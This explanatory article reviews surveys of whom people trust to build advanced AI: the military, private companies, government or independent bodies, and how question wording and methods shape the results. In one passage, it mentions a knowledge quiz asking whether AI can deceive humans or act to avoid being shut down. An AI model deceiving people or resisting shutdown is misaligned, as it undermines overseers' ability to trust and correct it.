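# Public attitudes to military and private-company involvement in AI development, and how information changes them

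## What the surveys ask and how to read their answers

Since the late 2010s, pollsters and academics have asked the public whom they trust with artificial intelligence (AI), including whether the military, private companies, both or neither should build advanced AI. Advanced AI means systems at or beyond the most capable now in existence, including ones that would match or exceed people at most mental work. A person's preferred developer is the kind of organization they want to build it. "Both" means that the military or another part of government shares the work with companies by contract or partnership. "Neither" can mean that a university or an international laboratory should build it, or that nobody should. Whether people prefer companies to the military, as is often claimed, depends partly on how pollsters ask the question.

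Private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now build the most capable AI systems, and some hold military contracts, but the military could also come to control such systems. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy to imagine that an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, the participants gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build it, meaning that the government both decides when development starts and stops and acquires the finished system. If such a project succeeded, they put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46%. Together, these figures imply about a 16% chance that a government-led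 project would build the system under military or intelligence control. That estimate is very uncertain, since the participants' 90% intervals for the first figure ran on average from 11% to 61%, and a three-hour workshop barely changed them. The breakdown of the 34% is more informative. Fourteen points went to a government-led consortium of laboratories and nine to a single private contractor, so a government project would probably still involve companies.

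### Building, using and regulating

Who should build AI, who may use it and who should regulate it are separate questions, though polls often combine them. For example, someone might think that companies should build a system, that the army may use it to find supply routes but not to pick targets, and that the legislature should write the rules for everyone.

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Centre for the Governance of AI (2019), a research institute then at Oxford. They asked how much confidence people had in various bodies "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". About 49% had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in the US military, and 44% in tech companies.

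In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked a question about use. They asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, including identifying potential targets for future air strikes. None of the six descriptions names the maker of the system, so the ratings don't show whether someone who finds all six uses entirely appropriate wants a company or the air force to write the software.

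In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had people in seven countries choose between proposals for regulating AI. In each proposal, "the actors developing the proposed regulation" were either government authorities or technology firms. American respondents slightly preferred government authorities, but this preference is about who should develop the rules and does not show that they want the government to build AI.

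The 2018 survey shows the gap within a single sample. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about confidence to "manage the development and use of AI", and only 26% trusted the federal government to do this, against 41% for tech companies. So Americans could think fairly well of the military as a builder of AI and still have little confidence in the federal government to manage it. The question about managing AI did not include the military.

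Other items are harder to classify. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems, and reported the answers as views on who should oversee them. But an operator runs a system while an overseer checks the operator, and most industries try to keep the two roles separate. The researchers argue that the public finds it easier to think about who runs AI than about governance in the abstract, and that many proposals for governing AI would restrict who may operate it. That is reasonable, but the answers still don't show who people think should build AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should "determine" its development, which could mean building it or regulating it. The Pew Research Center's April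 2025 item, which the institute cites in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, concerned confidence in US companies to "develop and use" AI responsibly. Respondents who trust a company to build a system but not to use it responsibly have no good way to answer that.

### Four formats

In a confidence rating, respondents judge each body separately. The ratings show how much people trust each one, and respondents can say they trust both the military and companies, or neither, but the ratings do not show which they would pick. In the 2018 survey, each person rated five bodies drawn at random from fifteen, so only about one respondent in ten rated both the military and tech companies.

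Asking people to choose one option from a list makes them compare the options, but the results depend on what the list includes. Sargent and colleagues offered the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above". Someone who wanted the army in charge had no closer option than "the U.S. Government". Similar options also split support, so a body can come first because its rivals resemble one another.

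Ratings and choices can point in opposite directions even when nobody's opinion differs. Suppose that 100 people rate the military and private companies from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal), the scale that Zhang and Dafoe used. Forty of them rate the military 3 and companies 0. The other sixty are lukewarm, and rate the military 1 and companies 2. The averages are:

- military: (40 × 3 + 60 × 1) / 100 = 1.8
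- companies: (40 × 0 + 60 × 2) / 100 = 1.2

The military has a much higher average rating, but if the same 100 people had to pick one, companies would win by 60 to 40. The results differ because the average reflects how strongly people feel, which a choice doesn't record. Companies also lead by 60% to 40% in the share of people who have at least "a fair amount" of confidence in them (a rating of 2 or 3), which is the figure that usually makes headlines. So a pollster with only the ratings could report either the military or companies as ahead.

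Some studies examine whether information changes these views. In a before-and-after design, researchers question the same people before and after showing them some material, without a comparison group, as in a 2022 study of Americans and Dutch people. This design shows whether answers changed but cannot show that the material caused the change, because answering a question twice may itself lead people to reconsider, and respondents may guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

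A randomised survey experiment deals with that problem by assigning texts to respondents at random. The groups then differ only by chance and in the text they read, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the text. In one such test, Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent one of three statements, saying that AI, robots, or both require careful management. Agreement was 84%, 82% and 82% respectively, with no detectable difference between the groups. An experiment of this kind measures the effect of one text on one set of people, usually within minutes of reading it. That does not show whether the effect lasts a week or survives an opponent's reply.

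In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each of 14,239 respondents nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. The researchers then calculated how often proposals with a given feature were chosen, averaging over the other features. Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points, and coming from government rather than technology firms raised it by about 3.

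This is the best of the four formats for weighing one consideration against another, but it does not show how many people hold a view. A difference of three points might reflect a mild lean across the whole population, or a small group that cares intensely about who writes the rules. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so respondents who chose against a feature did not necessarily reject it. Respondents also chose the proposal labelled "Proposal 1" 56% of the time, whatever it contained. Random assignment spreads that bias evenly over the features, but an ordinary poll that always lists the same body first has no such protection.

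### Samples, missing answers and wording

Every percentage from a sample carries a margin of error. If a pollster draws *n* people at random and a share *p* of them gives some answer, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In about 95 of 100 random samples of the same size, the sample's share will lie within the margin of error of the population's share. For a share of 50%, the margin is about 14 percentage points with 50 people, 4.4 with 500 and 2.2 with 2,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

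A survey result's margin of error depends on how many people answered the item, which may be far fewer than the full sample. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, only 638 of the 2,000 respondents rated the military and 674 rated tech companies. Each share therefore has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, and the difference between the two has a margin of about 5.4 points. The military led by 5 points, so this survey alone does not establish that Americans trusted the military more than tech companies to build AI.

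The formula also assumes a random sample of the population, but many of these surveys recruit from online panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires. YouGov (2026), for instance, says it selected respondents from its opt-in panel to represent US adult citizens. For the 2018 survey, the firm interviewed 2,387 people and matched them down to 2,000 on gender, age, race and education. Matching can correct for traits the pollster measures, but it can do little if people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than other people, which could bias the results of a survey about AI.

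Weighting corrects some of the remaining imbalance by counting underrepresented kinds of respondent more heavily, but it makes the estimates less precise. Few Indians with little schooling took part in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, so some Indian respondents carry a weight of 17. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, estimates the effective sample size by dividing the actual sample size by 1 plus the squared standard deviation of the weights (when their mean is 1). For India that is 2,060 / (1 + 2.39²), so the weighted sample is about as precise as an unweighted one of 307 people, and the margin of error grows from 2.2 to 5.6 percentage points. Inattention also adds noise. Only 61% of the full sample passed a check that told them to tick "Radio" and "TikTok" and nothing else, although the findings were similar, and if anything slightly stronger, among those who passed.

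"Don't know" answers can change a ranking. In the 2018 survey, 44% expressed confidence in tech companies to develop AI and 40% in a non-profit research organisation, but 23% had no view of the non-profit, against 12% for tech companies. Among those with a view, the figures were 51% for tech companies and 52% for the non-profit. When a Brookings poll of the same period asked who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed, half the respondents gave no opinion, and the most popular answer, the general public, got 19%. "None of the above" is even harder to interpret. It was the most common reply in Sargent and colleagues' survey, and they read it as having no opinion, but a person who distrusts every body on the list would choose it too.

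A survey's wording and sponsorship also matter when interpreting its results. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% agreed that it is up to technology firms to limit what customers do with their products, whether or not the government likes it. A second item asked respondents to choose between the companies' right to restrict their AI and a requirement to give the military full access for national security. Support for the companies fell to 53%, while 29% favored full access. The two items differ in substance as well as tone, so wording alone does not explain the 14-point drop. Still, a sponsor can lead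 with either figure, and ITIF's announcement opened with the 67%.

People agree most easily with statements that mention no drawback. In *New Poll*, Rocco reports for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that 75% of Americans want decisions about lethal force to involve meaningful human judgment "rather than being left entirely to AI systems". Few people would defend the alternative as phrased. A 2025 Gallup question, which Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, gave a drawback for each option. Respondents could choose to keep the rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Since 80% still chose the rules, that result is harder to attribute to one-sided wording.

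Comparisons between years need similar care. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports a lack of good tracking studies, which repeat the same question over time. When the wording, the list of organisations and the panel have all changed between two polls, the results may differ even if no one has changed their mind.

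## Whom people trust to build advanced AI

The most detailed figures on who should build AI are also among the oldest, because few pollsters repeat their questions. They date from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released. At that time, Americans associated AI with voice assistants, driverless cars and social robots. Pollsters have since mostly asked who should make decisions about AI, usually without including the military as an option.

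### The 2018 ratings

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans in 2018 how much confidence they had in fifteen bodies to develop AI, and in a partly different list of bodies to manage it. The table shows the share of people with at least a fair amount of confidence in each body to develop AI. It also gives the average scores for both tasks, from 0 (no confidence) to 3 (a great deal), taken from the Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*.

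| Body | Confidence to build AI | Average, building | Average, managing |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50% | 1.56 | not asked |
| US military | 49% | 1.56 | not asked |
| Tech companies | 44% | 1.44 | 1.33 |
| Microsoft | 44% | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| International research organization (such as CERN) | 41% | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Amazon | 40% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Non-profit (such as OpenAI) | 40% | 1.44 | not asked |
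| Google | 39% | 1.34 | 1.20 |
| National Security Agency | 38% | 1.28 | not asked |
| Apple | 37% | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| FBI | 35% | 1.21 | not asked |
| CIA | 35% | 1.21 | not asked |
| NATO | 30% | 1.17 | not asked |
| US civilian government | 30% | 1.16 | not asked |
| Facebook | 19% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| US federal government | not asked | not asked | 1.05 |

Universities and the military tied for first place in public confidence. The military's five-point lead over tech companies is within the margin of error, but the gap between their average scores, 0.12, is slightly larger than its margin of about 0.10. More people had a great deal of confidence in the military (17%) than in tech companies (10%), while the shares with no confidence at all were nearly equal, at 14% and 15%. These results run against the claim that people prefer companies to the military, and at most could support a tie between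 the two.

Respondents trusted the military more than individual firms, by ten points over Google and about thirty over Facebook. They also trusted "tech companies" as a category more than any of the five firms listed, which averaged 36%, or 40% without Facebook. A pollster who names a firm may therefore find less trust than one who asks about companies in general.

Trust differs more within government than between the military and companies. The military scored 49%, the civilian government 30%, and the three security agencies fell in between. Most of the recent surveys offer only "the government" as an alternative to companies, so their results are weak evidence about trust in the military.

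People trusted tech companies to manage AI more than they trusted the federal government, with average scores of 1.33 and 1.05. The list they rated did not include the military or universities. Only the Partnership on AI (an association of tech companies, academics and civil society groups) and non-government scientific organizations (the example given was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) scored slightly higher than tech companies, both at 1.35. About one person in five had no opinion of either. People trusted nearly every company a little less to manage AI than to build it, except Facebook, whose two scores were too close to tell apart.

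Zhang and Dafoe thought the answers reflected general attitudes to public institutions. They cited a 2016 Pew survey in which an overwhelming majority had confidence in the military and in scientists to act in the public interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. If they are right, the ratings reflect opinions of the military and of companies more than views about AI, and should change when opinions of those institutions change.

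These ratings are also about AI in general, not strictly advanced AI. Zhang and Dafoe described AI to respondents as systems for tasks that usually need human intelligence, and gave examples such as translation and disease diagnosis. They asked separately about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outdo the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Support for developing it was 31% and opposition was 27%, but they did not ask who should develop it.

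### Machine-learning researchers

Machine-learning researchers gave very different answers. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents rated, again from 0 to 3, how much they would trust an organization that could "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI" to do so in the public's best interests.

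Researchers working in the United States gave the US military a trust rating of 0.73, less than half the public's 1.56. They gave most Western tech companies moderate ratings, with OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft the highest and Facebook the lowest. (The public had rated OpenAI as an example of a non-profit, but it had by then announced that it would become a "capped-profit" company.) The Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba scored below every American company except Facebook. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations such as CERN received the highest ratings, above 2.0. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74.

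Researchers also trusted the government of the country where they worked more than its military. The American public differed from them on this, as it did on companies, and trusted its military much more than its civilian government.

Some of the gap in trust in the military probably comes from the wording. The public rated the military on developing AI, whereas the researchers rated it on shaping both the development and the use of advanced AI, which for a military includes weapons. Zhang and colleagues found that 58% of researchers strongly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on logistics algorithms for the military. If their own organization decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Many researchers therefore object to particular military projects but not to all military work. Only 17% of the 3,030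 researchers contacted completed any of the survey, and those with strong views on ethics may have been more likely to reply. Still, the difference between the researchers' 0.73 and the public's 1.56 is very large on a scale of three points. Machine-learning researchers do trust companies more than the military, but anyone who talks mostly to them would wrongly conclude that people in general do too.

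### How the baseline has aged

The American public trusts both institutions less than it did in 2018. In the Reagan Foundation's *National Defense Survey* (2025), 81% of respondents had a great deal of or some confidence in the military's ability to keep the country safe. Fewer were confident that it can act in a professional and nonpolitical manner (67%) or prevent a cyber-attack (64%). These two abilities are arguably closer to what building AI for the public would require. Liberty Nation, a news site, reports from the same survey that 49% had a great deal of confidence in the military as an institution, down 21 points from 2018.

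Trust in companies has fallen too. In a poll described in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 52% of voters named Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% named big government. In 2019, 35% had named Big Tech and 58% big government. This 28-point swing suggests that the clear leads in trust companies had over civilian government in 2018, for both building and managing AI, may not have lasted.

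Questions about AI itself also suggest that trust has fallen, though less clearly. In 2018, 43% had little or no confidence in tech companies to develop AI in the public interest. In April 2025, Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly, but the added word "use" may explain part of the difference. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024, so trust has not fallen steadily.

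### Who should determine development

The most detailed recent survey on advanced AI is one that the firm Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute. The firm interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and described two kinds of system to them. "Expert-level AI" would perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and pursue complex goals on its own. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

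Respondents most often wanted international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop each kind of advanced AI. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the technology companies developing the systems rank fourth for both kinds, and the military is not in the top four for either. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that international and independent scientific organizations together had the support of around half of adults, and that national agencies came a very close second to the international organizations.

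Many respondents questioned whether anyone should build these systems at all. For expert-level AI, 17% thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 40% wanted development to halt until the systems are proven safe and controllable. The share who said never rose to 30% for superhuman AI. People who hold that view can still name a scientific body as the right one to "determine whether" development goes ahead, perhaps because they expect it to refuse. Support for scientific organizations on this question therefore does not amount to support for an international laboratory that would build such systems.

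Whom people trusted also varied with how much they knew about AI. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on 16 items about what AI can already do. The 24% who got at least 12 right ranked international scientific organizations first and independent ones second. The middle group, 61% of the sample, had international scientific organizations and national regulators in its top two places. The 15% who got seven or fewer right ranked the technology companies first for both kinds of AI.

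The quiz measures concern about AI as well as knowledge of it, so the results don't establish that understanding AI makes people trust companies less. Its items included whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to have heard that it can. The lowest-scoring group was also younger, less educated and more Republican than the sample as a whole, and with about 300 members, its results have a margin of error of nearly 6 points. Other measures of familiarity show the opposite pattern. People who use AI often, work in the tech industry or call themselves experts were more open to company involvement than the high scorers. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of the low scorers.

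### Partnerships

Sargent and colleagues found a preference for shared control when they asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. They surveyed the American Life Panel, a survey panel run by the research organization RAND, in March and April 2025 and showed the options in random order. Many people answered "none of the above". Among the rest, more than half chose either the public-private or the multinational partnership, and private firms and the US government received moderate support.

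Sargent and colleagues also estimated who chose what, using a multinomial logit model. For each trait, such a model estimates how the odds of choosing a given option, rather than "none of the above", change when the other traits stay the same. A coefficient *b* means that the odds multiply by *e*^*b*. The importance that people attached to monitoring AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, had a coefficient of 0.208 for a multinational partnership and −0.097 for private firms. Compare two otherwise similar people who rate monitoring at 5 and at 10:

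- multinational partnership: *e*^(5 × 0.208) ≈ 2.8 times the odds
- private firms: *e*^(5 × −0.097) ≈ 0.6 times the odds

People who wanted AI watched closely were less likely than others to choose private firms and more likely to choose international bodies, but about equally likely to choose a public-private partnership, where the coefficient was close to zero. People in households with incomes of at least $100,000 a year had nearly three times the odds of the poorest group of choosing a partnership, and men had about 2.6 times the odds of women. Men also had 2.6 times the odds of women of choosing private firms. This could mean that they trust companies more, or only that they are more willing to name someone when a pollster asks.

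Support for multinational control seems to weaken when people are told what the United States would give up. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of the same panel rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10. A multinational partnership might require giving up some of that leadership, but the list of options didn't mention this trade-off. *AI Governance*, from the newsletter fathomai, reports that 83% of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until its risks are better understood, when the question named no trade-off. They split nearly evenly on international coordination to manage the slowdown, and support fell further when the question said that the United States would give up some control over its own decisions. Gallup still found majorities for multilateral cooperation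 in developing AI in 2025, so Americans seem to like working with other countries more than giving them a say over American decisions.

### Companies, the military and independent experts

AI companies were the least trusted institution in the largest of these surveys. In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, on behalf of Anthropic, whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026) reports that 43% trusted independent experts, 20% the federal government, 20% international bodies, 19% state and local government, and 15% AI companies. The five-point gap between AI companies and the federal government is far outside the margin of error for a sample this size. Anthropic is itself an AI company, so the result is hard to attribute to bias in favor of its own industry, although it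 does fit Anthropic's calls for outside regulation. The report gives no figure for trust in the military.

The most direct recent comparison of the military with companies comes from a poll Morning Consult ran for ITIF on 25 February 2026. Asked whom they trust most with AI decisions, 14% of respondents chose the military and 14% chose AI companies. An independent scientific or ethics review board came first with 22%, and 25% were not sure. The margin of error on the difference between the military and companies is a little over 2 points, so neither can have been far ahead.

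That tie does not prove that the military has lost the edge it had in 2018. In the earlier survey, people rated each body separately as a builder of AI, whereas Morning Consult recorded only which body they trusted most with decisions about AI. The poll also took place during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and dealt largely with military uses of AI and surveillance. More than half of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute, but the surrounding questions could have affected how they interpreted "AI decisions."

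Independent experts did well in all three of these recent lists. The word "independent" probably helps, since it praises as well as describes, and an unnamed review board has no scandals or unpopular executives for people to hold against it. Such a board also wouldn't build anything, so someone who picks it may be happy for a company or the air force to do the engineering as long as someone else checks the work. In 2018, when the question was only about building, university researchers were the most trusted civilian group but did no better than the military.

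### Public ownership and government control

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that nationalization would accelerate a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Hours later, according to Fortune (2026), Trump effectively endorsed the premise of Sanders's plan. The Cato Institute estimated that his administration already held stakes in roughly 20 private companies.

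The polling firm Verasight tested the proposal on 18 and 19 June with 1,690 adults. It told a random half that the plan came from Senator Sanders and the other half only that it came from "a Senator". According to Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), support was 64% with the name and 69% without it. The five-point difference is about the size of the survey's margin of error, so the name may have made no difference.

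The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) based its headline on the 69% figure and linked the result to layoffs in the tech industry. It also reported objections, including property rights and the risk of scaring off investment. The result also calls for caution because the ownership question had no "not sure" option, so everyone who answered had to take a side on a bill that many had presumably never heard of. When Verasight asked in the same survey whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine if a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Half of the support for public ownership could likewise come from people without a firm opinion.

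Owning half of a company's stock is also different from building its AI systems, because a public fund could hold that stake while the same engineers went on working for the same managers. People who like the plan may want a share of the profits, and Sanders promoted it partly on those terms, arguing that the wealth AI creates should improve everyone's life. None of these polls asked whether the government should build advanced AI in its own laboratory, as the Manhattan Project did with the atomic bomb, or whether the military should run one, and we can't infer the answers from support for a public stake.

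When asked who should control AI, as opposed to who should own it, people now favor the government over companies by a wide margin. Among Verasight's respondents, 30% trusted the US government more to judge whether the model was safe, and 14% trusted Anthropic more. On safety disputes in general, 49% wanted the government to have the final say, 15% wanted companies to have it, and 35% were unsure. In the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, a group that polls on AI policy, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by nearly three to one. These questions are about regulation, and a person can want strict regulators because they expect companies to keep building AI.

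People tend to choose a shared arrangement when a poll offers one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, in which people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. They doubted that companies would manage it responsibly on their own, and more of them wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. This arrangement is closer to government supervision than to joint development.

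### The results side by side

| Survey | Country | Question type | Military | Companies | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | US | Rating: build AI | 49% | 44% | University researchers, 50% |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | US | Rating: manage AI | not offered | 41% | Tech companies, level with scientific bodies |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Several; military score from US-based researchers | Rating, 0 to 3: shape advanced AI | 0.73 | moderate for most Western firms | Scientific bodies, above 2.0 |
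| Sargent and colleagues, 2025 | US | One choice: manage and operate AI | not offered | moderate support | "None of the above"; then the two partnerships |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | US | Who should determine development | not in top four | fourth place | International scientific organizations |
| Anthropic, 2025 | US | Trust to make decisions on AI | not reported | 15% | Independent experts, 43% |
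| ITIF, February 2026 | US | Most trusted on AI decisions | 14% | 14% | Independent review board, 22% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | US | Who judges a model safe | not offered | 14% (Anthropic) | US government, 30%, among those with a view |
| Verasight, June 2026 | US | Final say in safety disputes | not offered | 15% | Government, 49% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | US | Support for public ownership of half the stock | does not apply | does not apply | Support, 64% to 69% |
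| CBS News, September 2026 | US | Who should manage AI | not offered | doubts about companies alone | Companies and government together |

Only a few survey results show more trust in companies than in other institutions. Machine-learning researchers trust companies more than the military. In a 2018 survey, people trusted companies more than the civilian government to build AI and more than the federal government to manage it, though the question about managing AI left out the military and universities. In 2025, companies were the most trusted among the minority who knew least about what AI can do. The military was ahead of companies only in the 2018 survey, by a small margin, when people rated each as a builder of AI.

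Only three of these surveys report results for both the military and companies, and a body other than these two ranked first in all three. In 2018 it was university researchers, who led the military by less than a point, effectively a tie. The lead was clear among researchers in 2019 and the public in 2026. In every survey since 2025 that reports no results for the military, a regulator, a panel of experts or a partnership ranked above companies. The military's position is harder to judge, because no survey after 2018 asked the American public to rate it as a builder of AI.

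## Why some people prefer companies and others the military

Pollsters rarely ask people both whom they want to build advanced AI and why, so the evidence on their reasons is mostly indirect. It comes from questions about military uses of AI, general measures of confidence in institutions, and interviews in which people described their views of AI in their own words. Researchers can still test a proposed reason if it predicts who will prefer which builder, or which kinds of AI people will object to, but several of the usual reasons have never been tested.

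### Weapons

Armies exist to fight, so people may assume that a military laboratory would build weapons and so prefer a company. If many people think this way, they are likely to object to military AI in general, and most strongly to AI that kills.

Americans seem to mind using AI-controlled weapons more than developing them. In ITIF's February 2026 poll, 49% supported research on these weapons but opposed deploying them, and another 21% favored deployment, so about 70% accepted the research. The machine-learning researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed objected to weapons more than to other military work.

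People's answers about AI in war also depend on the example they are given. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) describes spoken answers that the polling firm recorded from 1,087 American adults in March and April 2026. When the firm asked about AI in war, opposition was the dominant theme. When it described how the US military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran, supporters were the largest group. Slingshot attributes the shift to one question being abstract and the other specific, but the questions also differed in details that could have changed the answers on their own. The first mentioned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the second mentioned a pace of targeting that would have been impossible without AI.

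### Six military uses in nine countries

The most thorough evidence on military AI is the nine-country study by Jungherr and colleagues. It concerns the use of AI by armed forces and did not ask who should build it. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each country between 28 January and 2 March 2026. They rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), so the midpoint is 4. Three uses are non-lethal and three are lethal, and within each set the AI takes over more of the decision:

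- **Supply routes:** AI studies satellite images to find enemy supply routes (non-lethal, supports decisions).
- **Evacuation:** AI recommends safe ways out of a combat zone (non-lethal, a human decides).
- **Jamming:** AI controls drones that disrupt enemy communications (non-lethal, autonomous).
- **Air strikes:** AI picks out possible targets for future air strikes (lethal, supports decisions).
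- **Attack options:** AI suggests attacks during combat, using live data (lethal, a human decides).
- **Autonomous defense:** an AI-controlled defense system finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved (lethal, autonomous).

| Country | Supply routes | Evacuation | Jamming | Air strikes | Attack options | Autonomous defense | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.47 | 5.52 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.39 |
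| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.33 | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.30 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.20 | 5.21 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 5.15 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.08 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| United States | 5.22 | 5.15 | 4.99 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 4.88 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 5.10 | 4.91 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 4.83 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 5.02 | 4.98 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 4.79 |
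| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.94 | 4.71 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 4.61 |
| Average | 5.27 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.05 | 4.92 | 4.51 | 4.99 |

In every country, people rated the lethal uses as a group lower than the non-lethal ones, and autonomous defense lowest of all. Taking the human out of the decision lowered the average rating by 0.42 points for lethal uses and by only 0.06 for non-lethal ones. Still, only the British average for autonomous defense was below the midpoint. Each combination of lethality and autonomy had just one example, so other details may have affected the ratings. For instance, evacuation saves lives, and a "defense system" probably sounds better than one that attacks.

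The averages probably overstate support, because they leave out people who gave no answer. The share who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. These people tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more to machines that kill. Many who did answer hold views that are hard to reconcile. Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, yet they gave 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Some may have pictured the system shooting down drones rather than killing people.

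Jungherr and colleagues compared three explanations for these opinions. People might apply their views of the benefits and risks of AI in general to military AI. They might object morally to machines that kill. Or they might see military AI as military power, in which case hawkish people, who more readily accept the use of force, should like it more. The researchers measured each attitude with several questions and fitted a regression that holds the other attitudes, age, sex and education constant. The table shows how many points a rating changes when an attitude rises by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average).

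| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous defense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sees benefits in AI | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Hawkishness | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Sees risks in AI | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Confidence in the international order | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Trust in major powers | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Moral objection to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Perceived benefits predict support best by a wide margin. On the original scales, each extra point of perceived benefit was associated with 0.45 more points of support, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. Moral objection barely predicted the overall rating, but it clearly predicted lower support for autonomous defense, the only use it directly addressed. The researchers conclude that everyday experience with AI may matter more than fear of killer robots. That goes beyond their data, since the benefit questions concerned economic growth, government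 planning, political parties and threats to humanity, not products that people use. A one-time survey also can't show that seeing benefits causes support for military AI.

Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people within the same country. The measured attitudes accounted for nearly half of the variation between countries. China and Taiwan, for example, had both the highest support and the highest perceived benefits. Germans, Italians, Spaniards and Finns who distrusted Russia were more favorable to military AI, as were Americans and Britons who trusted the United States. These effects were small, at about 0.05 points of support for each point of trust. The country averages are only roughly comparable, because people in different countries may use the scale differently.

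### Why perceived risk goes with more support

People who saw AI as riskier supported military AI more, with each extra point of perceived risk associated with 0.10 more points of support. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted that these people would oppose it. Their main suggestion is a security dilemma, in which each country arms because it fears that others will. If AI is dangerous and rivals will use it anyway, people may want their own military to have it. They also suggest that people who rated AI as risky may simply think it matters, or may know enough about it to see both its benefits and its dangers. Their data can't separate these explanations.

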